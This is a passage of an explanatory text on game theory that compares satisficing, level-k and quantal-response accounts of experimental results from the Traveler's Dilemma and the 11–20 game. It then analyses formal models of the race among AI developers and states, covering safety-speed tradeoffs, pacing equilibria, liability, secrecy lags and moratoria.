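The Traveler's Dilemma has the same rules as the testing game. Its only Nash equilibrium is for both players to make the lowest claim, however large the bonus for claiming less than the other player. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had 50 economics students play it with claims from 180 to 300 cents, once with a bonus of 180 cents and once with a bonus of 5 cents. With the large bonus, nearly 80% chose the Nash claim of 180 cents, and the average claim was 201. With the small bonus, about the same share claimed the maximum or close to it, and the average was 280.

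Practice does not remove the effect. In a 1999 experiment by Capra, Goeree, Gomez and Holt, students played repeatedly with changing partners and could claim from 80 to 200 cents. Goeree and Holt give the average claims in the last three rounds:

| Bonus (cents) | Average claim | Claims that would pay more than 200 when the other player claims 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 195 | 4 |
| 10 | 186 | 9 |
| 20 | 119 | 19 |
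| 25 | 138 | 24 |
| 50 | 85 | 49 |
| 80 | 81 | 79 |

With a bonus of 5, the average rose from about 180 in the first round to 196 in the fifth, so these players moved further from the Nash equilibrium as they gained experience.

The last column, which assumes claims in whole cents, shows how satisficing could account for the pattern. If both players claim 200, few other claims would pay a player more when the bonus is small, but many would when it is large. Each number in the column is also the most, in cents, that a player could gain by switching, so satisficing by a payoff threshold predicts the same pattern as satisficing by rank. If every player accepts any of their best 25 replies, any pair of equal claims is a satisficing equilibrium when the bonus is 25 or less. With a bonus of 50 or 80, equal claims qualify only up to 104, and the actual averages were 85 and 81.

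However, 25 was chosen to fit the results. It also doesn't explain why players with a bonus of 5 claimed about 195 instead of 80, since either claim would have been good enough.

Quantal response equilibrium, the main rival explanation, does predict where in the range the claims will fall. It assumes that players make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff, and that they allow for each other's mistakes. In the usual version, the probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(π/μ), where π is the action's expected payoff and μ is the amount of noise. Players almost always choose a best response when μ is close to 0 and choose almost at random when it is very large.

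In the 2001 experiment, a player who claimed 300 against a rival's 180 would lose only 5 cents when the bonus was small, but 180 cents when it was large. High claims should therefore be more common with a small bonus. This makes a high claim a better reply, which pushes claims up further. Goeree and Holt report that the model's predictions were close to the claims in the last five rounds of the 1999 experiment.

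Confusion alone probably doesn't explain high claims. *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* cites an experiment in which 38 of 45 game theorists claimed at least 90, where the maximum claim was 100.

*Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma* describes a test that varied each player's bonus and penalty separately from the other player's. Changing only a player's own bonus affected claims as much as changing both players' bonuses. This fits satisficing, because the ranking of a player's replies depends only on that player's payoffs. But when a player's own bonus was low, raising the other's bonus also reduced claims, which suggests that players considered what the other would do.

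A recent experiment is harder for either theory to explain. In *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (Capra, Holt and Lin, 2025), one player chose before the other, who could not see the choice. Claims ranged from 4 to 8. First movers claimed 5.57 on average and second movers claimed 6.14. The Nash claim was chosen by 37% of first movers and 15% of second movers. The order of moves does not affect payoffs, so players with a fixed *k* or a fixed amount of noise should behave the same in either position.

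### A few steps of reasoning

Arad and Rubinstein had 108 economics students in Tel Aviv, none of whom had studied game theory, play the 11–20 game. Each player requests between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount, plus a bonus of 20 if the request is exactly one shekel less than the other player's. The students each made one choice and then had to explain it in writing. Another 53 students played a "costless" version, in which every request below 20 paid the same 17 shekels, plus any bonus.

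| Request | Nash equilibrium, original game | Students, original game | Students, costless version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 6% | 15% |
| 19 | 10% | 12% | 40% |
| 18 | 15% | 30% | 21% |
| 17 | 20% | 32% | 9% |
| 16 | 25% | 6% | 4% |
| 15 | 25% | 1% | 4% |
| 11 to 14 | 0% | 13% | 8% |

Arad and Rubinstein designed the game to study level-k thinking. Level-0 players follow a simple impulse and ask for 20. Players at each higher level ask for one less than those at the level below, so level-1 players ask for 19 and level-2 players for 18. In the original game, 74% of students asked for 17, 18 or 19, and most of them explained their choice with this kind of reasoning. Hardly anyone described taking more than three steps.

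Pradelski and Tarbush note that the high requests are consistent with satisficing equilibrium for values of *k* up to 4. The fit is poor for lower values. If we pair the students at random, about 2% of pairs form a satisficing equilibrium when *k* is 2, 14% when *k* is 3, and 54% when *k* is 4. Two students who both make the most common request, 17, are in equilibrium only when *k* is at least 5.

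This comparison is a little unfair, because the students had to choose without knowing the other's request. A fairer test is what each request would have earned on average against the whole class. The best was 17, which would have earned 23 shekels, followed by 16 with 22.4 and 18 with 20.4. About a third of the students asked for 17. Only 6% asked for 16, and five times as many asked for 18, so the costlier mistake was more common. Level-k thinking accounts for this, because asking for 16 takes four steps of reasoning.

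Results from the costless version also favour level-k thinking over satisficing. Against any request above 11, one number wins the bonus, 20 ranks second, and all other numbers tie for third. Satisficing with *k* = 3 therefore allows every combination of requests, so it cannot explain why 70% of students chose 17, 18 or 19.

Rearranging the numbers produces the opposite result. In *Noisy Introspection in the "11–20" Game*, Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016) showed 72 students in Zurich a row of ten boxes containing the amounts from 11 to 20. A student won the bonus by choosing the box immediately to the left of the other player's. When the amounts rose from left to right, the results resembled those in Tel Aviv. In an "extreme" version, 20 stayed on the far right, but the other amounts fell from 19 on the far left to 11 beside the 20. A level-1 player should now choose 11, and reaching 19 takes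 nine steps. Yet 27% of choices were 20, and a substantial share were 19.

Satisficing does better here than level-k thinking. When *k* is 2, both players choosing 19 is an equilibrium, because no box lies further left and only 20 would pay more. Both choosing 20 is also an equilibrium. But quantal response also explains the choice of 19, which pays only 1 less than 20 and may win the bonus if other people's choices are spread out.

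Goeree and colleagues fitted several models to the original game and used them to predict choices in five variations. Another 72 students played some of these variations with smaller amounts. Quantal response scored 79% on a scale from 0% for random guessing to 100% for reproducing the observed frequencies. A model combining payoff-sensitive mistakes with different depths of reasoning scored 81%, and four versions of level-k scored between 17% and 60%. The comparison did not include satisficing equilibrium, which nobody had yet proposed under that definition.

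### Trying each action once

Sampling equilibrium assumes that players know very little about the game. *Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1998) gives the example of a newcomer to a town who tries each route to work once, then always takes the one that was best. Unusual traffic on the day of a trial may mislead the newcomer. In equilibrium, the share of players who use each action equals the chance that it does best when a player tries every action once.

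Suppose action A pays 2 against a player using A and 4 against one using B, while B pays 3 against A and 1 against B. Let *p* be the share of players who use A. A newcomer tries A against one player and B against another, then adopts whichever paid more. B pays more only if both opponents use A, which happens with probability *p*<sup>2</sup>. In equilibrium *p* must therefore equal 1 − *p*<sup>2</sup>, so *p* is about 62%, compared with 75% in the Nash equilibrium.

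Unlike Simon's satisficers, these players try every option and take the one with the best result, though they can still end up with an inferior action. Pradelski and Tarbush find that sampling equilibrium is also consistent with the results of the 11–20 game.

### Cooperation in repeated games

In repeated games, many people cooperate more when others cooperated in the previous round, a pattern called conditional cooperation. In some experiments, people respond this way only if they also cooperated in that round themselves, which is called moody conditional cooperation.

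Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, showed that aspiration-based learning can produce both patterns. They simulated 100 players on a grid, each playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against four neighbours for 25 rounds. Players scored 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector scored 5 and a lone cooperator 0. The players had a fixed aspiration level and became more likely to repeat an action that satisfied them, without looking at what their neighbours had done.

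Suppose the aspiration level is 0.5. A player who cooperates earns an average of at least 0.75 if any neighbour cooperates but nothing if they all defect, so the neighbours' choices affect whether this player will cooperate again. A player who defects earns at least 1, and is therefore satisfied, whatever the neighbours do.

The simulations matched the experimental patterns only when aspirations were between 0 and 1, low enough that players were satisfied even with mutual defection. The patterns disappeared when the aspiration level was 2, between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. But an earlier model by Cimini and Sánchez, which used a different learning rule, produced moody cooperation with aspirations in that middle range, so the patterns don't show what payoffs people aspire to.

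Ezaki and colleagues don't prove that people are aspiration learners, either. They compared their simulations with the general patterns in earlier experiments and collected no new data from people. People may instead respond to what their neighbours do. An experimenter could test this by paying occasional bonuses at random. A bonus would make an aspiration learner more likely to repeat what they had just done, but it wouldn't affect someone who was responding to their neighbours.

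### How to test for satisficing

The Halving game, in which the best reply is usually to ask for half as many marbles as the other player, could distinguish satisficing from level-k thinking. Even when *k* is 4, nobody in a satisficing equilibrium asks for fewer than 8 of the 10 marbles, while level-k players at level 2 or above ask for 5 or fewer. Experimenters usually classify most people as level 2 or 3, so level-k theory predicts mainly low requests. Pradelski and Tarbush worked out these predictions but did not test them on people.

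High requests would be evidence against level-k thinking, but they wouldn't prove that people satisfice, since some players may ask for 10 only because it is the largest number. An experimenter would also need to ask what each player expects the other to request. A player who expects the other to ask for 10 and still asks for 10 is accepting a second-best reply. Even then, the reason might be kindness, since asking for 5 would leave the other player with nothing.

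Records of players' reasoning could help show whether they satisfice. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) describes experiments in which two teammates each write a suggested choice and an argument for it before seeing the other's. The experimenters replicated an earlier study with this method, then applied it to the puzzle that Goeree and colleagues had found in the 11–20 game.

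Pradelski and Tarbush also devised a test that uses only players' choices, so the experimenter doesn't need to know how they rank the results. It is applied to one player at a time, with that player's choices grouped by what the others did. The player passes if, within each group, some ranking of the actions puts every choice among the best *k* available at the time.

For example, suppose a firm's rival always tests for 11 weeks, and the firm can choose from only three options at a time:

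| Weeks available | Firm's choice |
|---|---|
| 8, 9, 10 | 8 |
| 9, 10, 11 | 9 |
| 8, 10, 11 | 10 |
| 8, 9, 11 | 11 |

One of the four lengths must be the firm's least favourite. Whichever it is, the firm chose it once when two better options were available, so its *k* cannot be 2. Satisficing equilibrium is therefore falsifiable. A computer can quickly find the smallest *k* that fits the data, but the result will not show why the player accepted less than the best.

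Pradelski and Tarbush wrote in April 2026 that they knew of no suitable data for testing whether people satisfice in games. The test needs many choices by the same players from different sets of options, while the other players' actions stay the same. Experimenters could instead use money to set the players' rankings, but the existing data sets of this kind offer too few actions. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) describes a large new collection of 11–20 games, with hundreds of versions that have different ranges and bonuses, but almost every participant made only one request.

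## Why would AI developers race faster than they would all like?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on industry and government to "pace" the most advanced AI, meaning to hold back its development so that safety work can keep up. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* reports that several rivals agreed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Such statements are easy to make, but they may be sincere. A developer that wants everyone to slow down can still lose out if it is the only one to do so.

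In the models below, nobody satisfices, and the result is an inefficient Nash equilibrium. The models differ in what makes racing worthwhile, and therefore in what would slow it down.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an influential early model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any number from 0 to a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

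A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams don't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams, and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team's precautions benefit it only if it wins, and they make winning less likely. In equilibrium, every team chooses this safety level, or 1 if the formula gives a higher number:

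s = μ / (n × e)

Teams choose differently if they know their own capability or everyone's. When μ is 2, the chances of disaster are:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, so its own precautions matter less to it. Enmity between teams also adds danger because it makes losing worse. Less obviously, information about rivals can add danger too. A team that knows it is weak can catch up only by cutting safety, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead.

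All the teams would prefer a safer race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses a similar model, gives the average payoff of each of *n* firms as:

(1/n) × safety + ((n − 1)/n) × (1 − e) × safety

If all teams choose the same safety level, each team's expected payoff rises with that level, however many teams there are. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and no information, each team's expected payoff is 0.08 in equilibrium and would be 0.20 if everyone chose full safety. But full safety is not an equilibrium, because a team that cut its safety level to 0.8 while the others stayed at 1 would raise its chance of winning from 20% to 30% and its expected payoff from 0.20 to 0.24.

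### Splitting resources among more firms

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team can go faster only by taking fewer precautions. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. They are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm's choice has to satisfy:

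speed + safety = the firm's resources

Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first. Spending on safety delays AGI but makes it less likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. To see why, suppose a firm's chance of being first equals its share of the industry's total speed. A firm without rivals is certain to be first, so speeding up doesn't improve its chance. If one of two equal firms goes 10% faster, its chance rises from 50% to about 52%. If one of ten equal firms does so, its chance rises from 10% to about 11%, a relative increase roughly twice as large.

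They also found a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. For example, suppose AGI has a 50% chance of being worth 10 to the winner and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 20. Winning is then worth 5 − 10 = −5 on average. If a rival is going to build AGI, a firm that stays out gets −10 on average, while a firm that joins with an even chance of winning gets 2.5 − 10 = −7.5. Joining is the better choice, although both firms would get 0 if neither built AGI.

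When every firm has more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the risk of catastrophe rises on one side of the critical size and falls on the other. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can do more safety work as well as move faster. Limiting computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with few competitors.

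A firm may be able to slow its rivals by credibly committing to move more cautiously, and in the model this can leave everyone better off. Firms may also favour regulation for selfish reasons, since a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to cut safety. This would explain why the heads of AI companies ask for limits while investing heavily in going faster.

The weakest assumption behind the result about the number of firms is the fixed pool of resources. It fits cases where a government breaks up a large developer or blocks a merger, but a new company usually brings its own money and chips. Its entry would then change the industry's total resources as well as how firms use them.

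### When the size of the catastrophe makes no difference

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that a larger potential catastrophe may not make developers more careful, because a catastrophe hurts the winner and the loser of the race equally.

Two players, such as states or companies, are each deciding when to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are:

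Leader: L = (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: F = SpV − (1 − p)D

V is the value of AGI, and S is the share of it that goes to the follower. The probability that AGI is safe is p, which rises with the time spent on safety research. D is the cost of a catastrophe to each player, and I is the leader's cost of deployment. A player would rather lead than follow if L is greater than F, so subtract one from the other:

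L − F = (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I − SpV + (1 − p)D

L − F = (1 − 2S)pV − I

The two terms containing D cancel out. A player that is choosing between leading and following therefore ignores the cost of a catastrophe, however large it is. If S is below one half, leading is better whenever:

V > I / ((1 − 2S)p)

Suppose the winner takes everything, so S is 0, and let p be 50% and I be 1. The value of AGI must then exceed these thresholds:

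| Condition | When D is 20 | When D is 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading is better than following | 2 | 2 |
| Deploying has a positive expected value for the leader | 22 | 202 |
| Deploying has a positive expected value for both players together | 42 | 402 |

If AGI is worth 10 and D is 20, the leader expects 5 − 10 − 1 = −6 and the follower expects −10. If D is 200, they expect −96 and −100. Leading is better by 4 in both cases, so each player hurries to deploy AGI even though it expects to be harmed more than helped. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". This region lies between the first two thresholds, so it grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

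If each player believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, the prospect of a worse catastrophe makes both hurry more. Suppose each player thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40% chance. The advantage of leading is then 6 when the harm from a catastrophe (D) is 20, and 24 when D is 200. Tan therefore doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race by itself. It might only convince each developer that the technology is too dangerous to leave to its rivals.

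Tan suggests two ways to change the payoffs:

- **Liability:** The leader pays a penalty that the follower does not. To make the leader wait until deployment benefits both players together, the penalty for an unsafe deployment has to be 2D. Tan acknowledges that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe as security, but a smaller penalty would still help.
- **Sharing the prize:** The follower gets part of the value of AGI. In the example with D at 20, the follower needs about 48% of it to delay deployment for as long.

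The weakest assumption is that if one player holds back, the other deploys anyway, though this is plausible near the end of a race. If each player expects the other to deploy tomorrow, deploying today adds very little risk and wins the whole prize, much like testing for one week less than a rival in the testing game.

But if a player expects its rival to wait, the harm from a catastrophe affects its choice again. In the example with D at 20, both players get 0 if both wait, but a player that deploys alone expects −6. Each player therefore does best to wait if the other waits, which makes the game a stag hunt. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* similarly finds that a state is partly deterred from breaking an agreement if it expects to suffer too from the catastrophe it might cause.

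### How much of the race is about winning?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much each incentive contributes to the race. In its model, three AI developers each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

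The hazard rate is higher when AI is more capable and improving faster, and it falls as safety knowledge builds up. Slowing down gives safety research more time but also prolongs exposure to danger. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the payoffs of all three. Unlike in Tan's model, a lab that slows down reduces the total danger, because its own research adds to that danger.

Gan defines the value of a month as how much one more month of delay reduces the total hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over the takeoff period. In the main scenario, a month's value is 8.3% when the labs race. If all three labs took one month longer, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would rise from 25% to about 27%.

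Labs that acted together would accept this delay, because waiting a month for their payoffs costs them only 0.25%. A lab acting alone compares different costs and benefits. If it slows down by a month, it removes only a third of the hazard that all three labs would remove together. It bears the full cost of waiting and also becomes less likely to win the prize of commercial leadership. In equilibrium, the two sides balance:

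value of a month / N = r + κ(N − 1)w / N

Multiplying both sides by the number of labs, N, gives Gan's main equation:

value of a month = Nr + κ(N − 1)w

Here r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it arrives a month later. The parameter w is the prize's share of the industry's final value, which Gan sets at one half. The parameter κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. Gan sets it at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

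The right-hand side has three parts:

| Incentive to race | Formula | Size (% a month) |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting: labs prefer to be paid sooner | r | 0.25 |
| Harm to others: each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| Contest: each lab wants to win the prize | κ(N − 1)w | 7.5 |

Gan then removes some of these incentives to see how the labs would behave:

| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
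|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the same pace for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Even labs that spend very little on capability eventually finish, because their computing power doubles every six months. Each lab's expected payoff is about 3.3 times as high under the common rule as in the race, even after subtracting what it loses by waiting, but no lab could do better by slowing down alone.

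The contest's share of the extra risk depends on which incentive Gan removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If each lab already counts all the hazard it adds, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39%. The average of the two figures is 65%. The two incentives reinforce each other, because a lab that ignores most of the harm it causes has less reason to hold back from racing for the prize.

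The weakest part of the analysis is that Gan doesn't measure the contest directly. The 18-month takeoff and the 75% risk come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, then chooses κ to make that their best response, so the contest accounts for whatever discounting and harm to others don't explain. If real labs race because they underestimate the danger, Gan would be wrongly attributing their speed to the prize.

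The result also depends on how dangerous AI is. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the value of a month falls to 1.7%, and the contest explains 44% of the gap on average. Below about 11.8%, discounting and harm to others would push labs past the assumed speed even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, but argues that the risk during a fast takeoff should be higher than general estimates.

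Like Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Gan finds that more competitors make the race more dangerous. In the main scenario, two labs would devote 11% of their computing power to capability and face a 53% risk. Four labs would devote 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% risk. This assumes that adding a lab doesn't change the total hazard at a given pace. If each new lab adds its own hazard, labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

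Gan is less optimistic about one lab setting an example. If one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their spending on capability only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would achieve.

If one lab slows down slightly, its rivals may speed up. In Gan's model, they slow down too only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each lab would keep without winning it, where N is the number of labs. That means more than three times as much with three labs and more than eight times with four. Whether rivals also slow down therefore depends on how much of the industry's value goes to the winner.

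### What would the White House Accord change?

On September 29, 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the US government. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an outside auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

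Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because a lab would still gain as much from speeding up. It could make the race safer if it led labs to do more safety research. But in the model, labs use some of the extra safety to go faster:

| Computing power spent on safety | Spent on capability when labs race | Risk when labs race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
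| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

The same thing happens if safety research becomes more productive. In most of the cases Gan tested, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk. Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory, but each lab could still choose its own speed. Gan did not examine how well the audits would work.

Publishing research could slow the race. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also advance the whole industry, so the lab would take full account of the danger its work added. Labs would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, labs could publish late or keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals could use what they published.

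### Is racing really a best response?

All these models assume that racing benefits a developer if its rivals race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this. People who favour racing usually treat the situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the other side does. The paper argues that they overlook how much racing adds to the risks, may overestimate the benefits of winning, and ignore that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

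If this is right, developers that race are making a mistake and could gain by slowing down, even without an agreement. Better information about the risks and benefits might then be enough to change their behaviour.

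## When would self-interested AI developers hold back?

Two profit-seeking firms may both hold back if a disaster would end their profits and each expects the other to slow down too. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out when this can happen. Each firm in the model holds back because it expects to earn the most that way, given what its rival does, so neither is settling for a payoff that is just good enough.

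Other researchers who have studied the same choice for states disagree about whether the AI race is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which holding back is never in a state's interest, or a stag hunt, in which it is if the other side also holds back.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Safety research and institutions improve at a fixed speed *g*, also between 0 and 1. If *g* is 0.6, a year of safety progress is enough for 0.6 years of full-speed development.

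A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the safety threshold, but then it can happen at any moment. The hazard rate depends only on that firm's distance above the threshold, and it stays the same or rises as the distance grows. The firm that is behind adds no risk. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until a disaster happens, a firm's yearly profit is:

e<sup>α × own capability − β × rival's capability</sup>

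Here α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows when it develops at full speed, and β is the rate at which its profit shrinks when its rival develops at full speed. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms' profits grow when both develop at full speed.

Suppose both firms are exactly at the safety threshold. They can pace, which means advancing at speed *g* and staying on the threshold, or they can race. A profit of 1 a year that grows at rate *n* is worth 1/(*r* − *n*) today, where *r* is the discount rate. If both firms pace, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) without risk, so each firm is worth:

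1 / (r − g(α − β))

If both race, profits grow at α − β, but a hazard rate of λ reduces their expected value in the same way as a higher discount rate. Each firm is then worth:

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if the first denominator is no larger than the second:

r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + λ

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth from racing, and the left-hand side is the danger it brings. The discount rate cancels out.

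This calculation treats λ as constant, but the danger may grow as the firms move further beyond the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh therefore replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would make racing as valuable as it is under the changing rate. The condition is otherwise the same, but patience now matters because patient firms give more weight to the greater danger later in the race.

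If α − β is 0.10 and *g* is 0.6, the firms hold back only if the effective hazard is at least 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 a year, which adds up to a 33% chance of disaster over ten years. They would accept any risk below that because they count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would hold back at a lower level of risk.

### When is pacing an equilibrium?

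Even if both firms prefer joint pacing, they may not reach it. Suppose α is 0.25 and β is 0.15, so α − β is still 0.10. There are two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 4% and (1 − *g*)α = 10%, which separate three cases:

- **Below 4%, only racing is an equilibrium.** A firm that races from the threshold faces the same danger whether or not its rival races too, and earns at least as much as it would if both raced. It can therefore always secure the value of joint racing, so no threat can hold it to a pacing agreement that is worth less.
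- **From 4% to 10%, both racing and pacing are equilibria.** Each firm is willing to pace if its rival does. But if the rival races, a firm that slows down falls behind without making anyone safer for long.
- **Above 10%, only pacing is an equilibrium.** Always racing no longer works as a strategy, because a firm with a lead would do better to slow down for a while even if its rival never does.

The second cutoff comes from the leader's choice when its rival is sure to race. If the leader paces, its profit doesn't grow (0.6 × 0.25 − 0.15 = 0). If it races, its profit grows 10% a year (0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10). Pacing is therefore worthwhile only if it avoids a hazard of more than 10% a year.

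Between the cutoffs, the firms face much the same problem as in a stag hunt. In an example with different numbers, Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader that slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader's expected payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if the leader had raced from the start. The leader does better by slowing down only if the rival also slows down once it has caught up.

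Firms also have less reason to hold back if they are already beyond the threshold, because they would have to pause until safety catches up, and their existing systems would remain dangerous while they wait. Suppose the hazard is 8% a year and the discount rate is 15%. Two equally capable firms will wait if safety can catch up within about three years. If it would take longer, both will keep racing, although they would have paced if they had started at the threshold.

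Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. Raising *g* from 0.6 to 0.8 halves both cutoffs, to 2% and 5%, because racing then adds less growth.

Firms in this model pace because it is their best response, not because they are satisficing. With an 8% hazard and a 15% discount rate, a firm is worth 11.1 times its current yearly profit if both firms pace, but only 7.7 times if it starts racing and its rival immediately does the same. With a 2% hazard, racing would be worth 14.3 times, so two firms that still paced would be giving up a better option, as satisficers might. If firms come to believe that the hazard is below 4%, those that pace as a best response will start racing, whereas satisficers might keep pacing.

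### Hidden progress

AI companies often have internal models that are more capable than anything they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. A firm sees its rival's progress only at deployment, which is also when the model starts to earn money and create risk.

A firm can therefore race in secret for the length of the lag, so a longer lag means it gains more by cheating. If the lag is one year and *g* is 0.6, the firm will be 0.4 years of full-speed development ahead when its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap because both firms are at full speed.

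With the same values of α, β and *g*, a 15% discount rate and a constant hazard, these are the longest lags at which pacing is still an equilibrium:

| Hazard rate a year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 4% | None |
| 4.5% | 11 months |
| 5% | 1.9 years |
| 6% | 4.1 years |
| 8% | 10.4 years |
| 10% or more | Any |

Secrecy therefore does the most damage when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Joint racing is an equilibrium however long the lag is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds, in a related model, that firms also go further and take more risk if there is a delay before they learn that a rival has stopped.

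Firms may gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a third-party evaluator working inside the companies, such as the nonprofit METR, could do this.

The model's weakest assumption is that both firms know where the safety threshold is. Real developers disagree about how safe their models are. If one firm thinks the threshold is lower than the other does, it may mistake its rival's pacing for racing and respond by racing too.

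### A moratorium between states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a state would choose to pause the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically relevant work. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. If a state that raced wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its ASI, which would harm both states equally. If a state that paused wins, its ASI is safe.

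One of the states always builds ASI eventually, even if both pause. Pausing here therefore means taking full precautions and reaching ASI later, which is a smaller sacrifice than giving it up.

The model has four variables:

- **Capability gap:** how far one state is ahead of the other.
- **Winner's advantage (*W*):** how much better it is to win than to lose safely. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so the winner takes everything when *W* is 1.
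- **Cost of losing control (*C*):** how bad an uncontrolled ASI would be, compared with how good a safe win would be. It can be greater than 1.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ):** Roussel and colleagues describe this as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible. Since one state always wins in their formulas, it actually measures how easily the state that is behind could win.

Suppose the states are equally capable, *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1. A state that races against a pausing rival then has an 82% chance of winning. Its expected payoffs are:

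| Own choice | Rival's choice | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race | Pause | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Race | Race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| Pause | Race | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |

These columns illustrate three of the model's four situations. When *C* is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, which Roussel and colleagues call "Preemption". When *C* is 3, each state does best by copying the other, so this is a stag hunt, or "Trust". When *C* is 10, pausing is better whatever the rival does, and the result is "Safe Harmony". The situation changes when *C* reaches about 1.6 and again at about 8.9.

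The fourth situation, "Subversion", arises only when one state is more capable than the other. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and *C* is 2. The leader prefers to pause even if the other state races, although pausing then cuts the leader's chance of winning to 62%. The other state prefers to race because it has little chance of winning otherwise.

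A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if:

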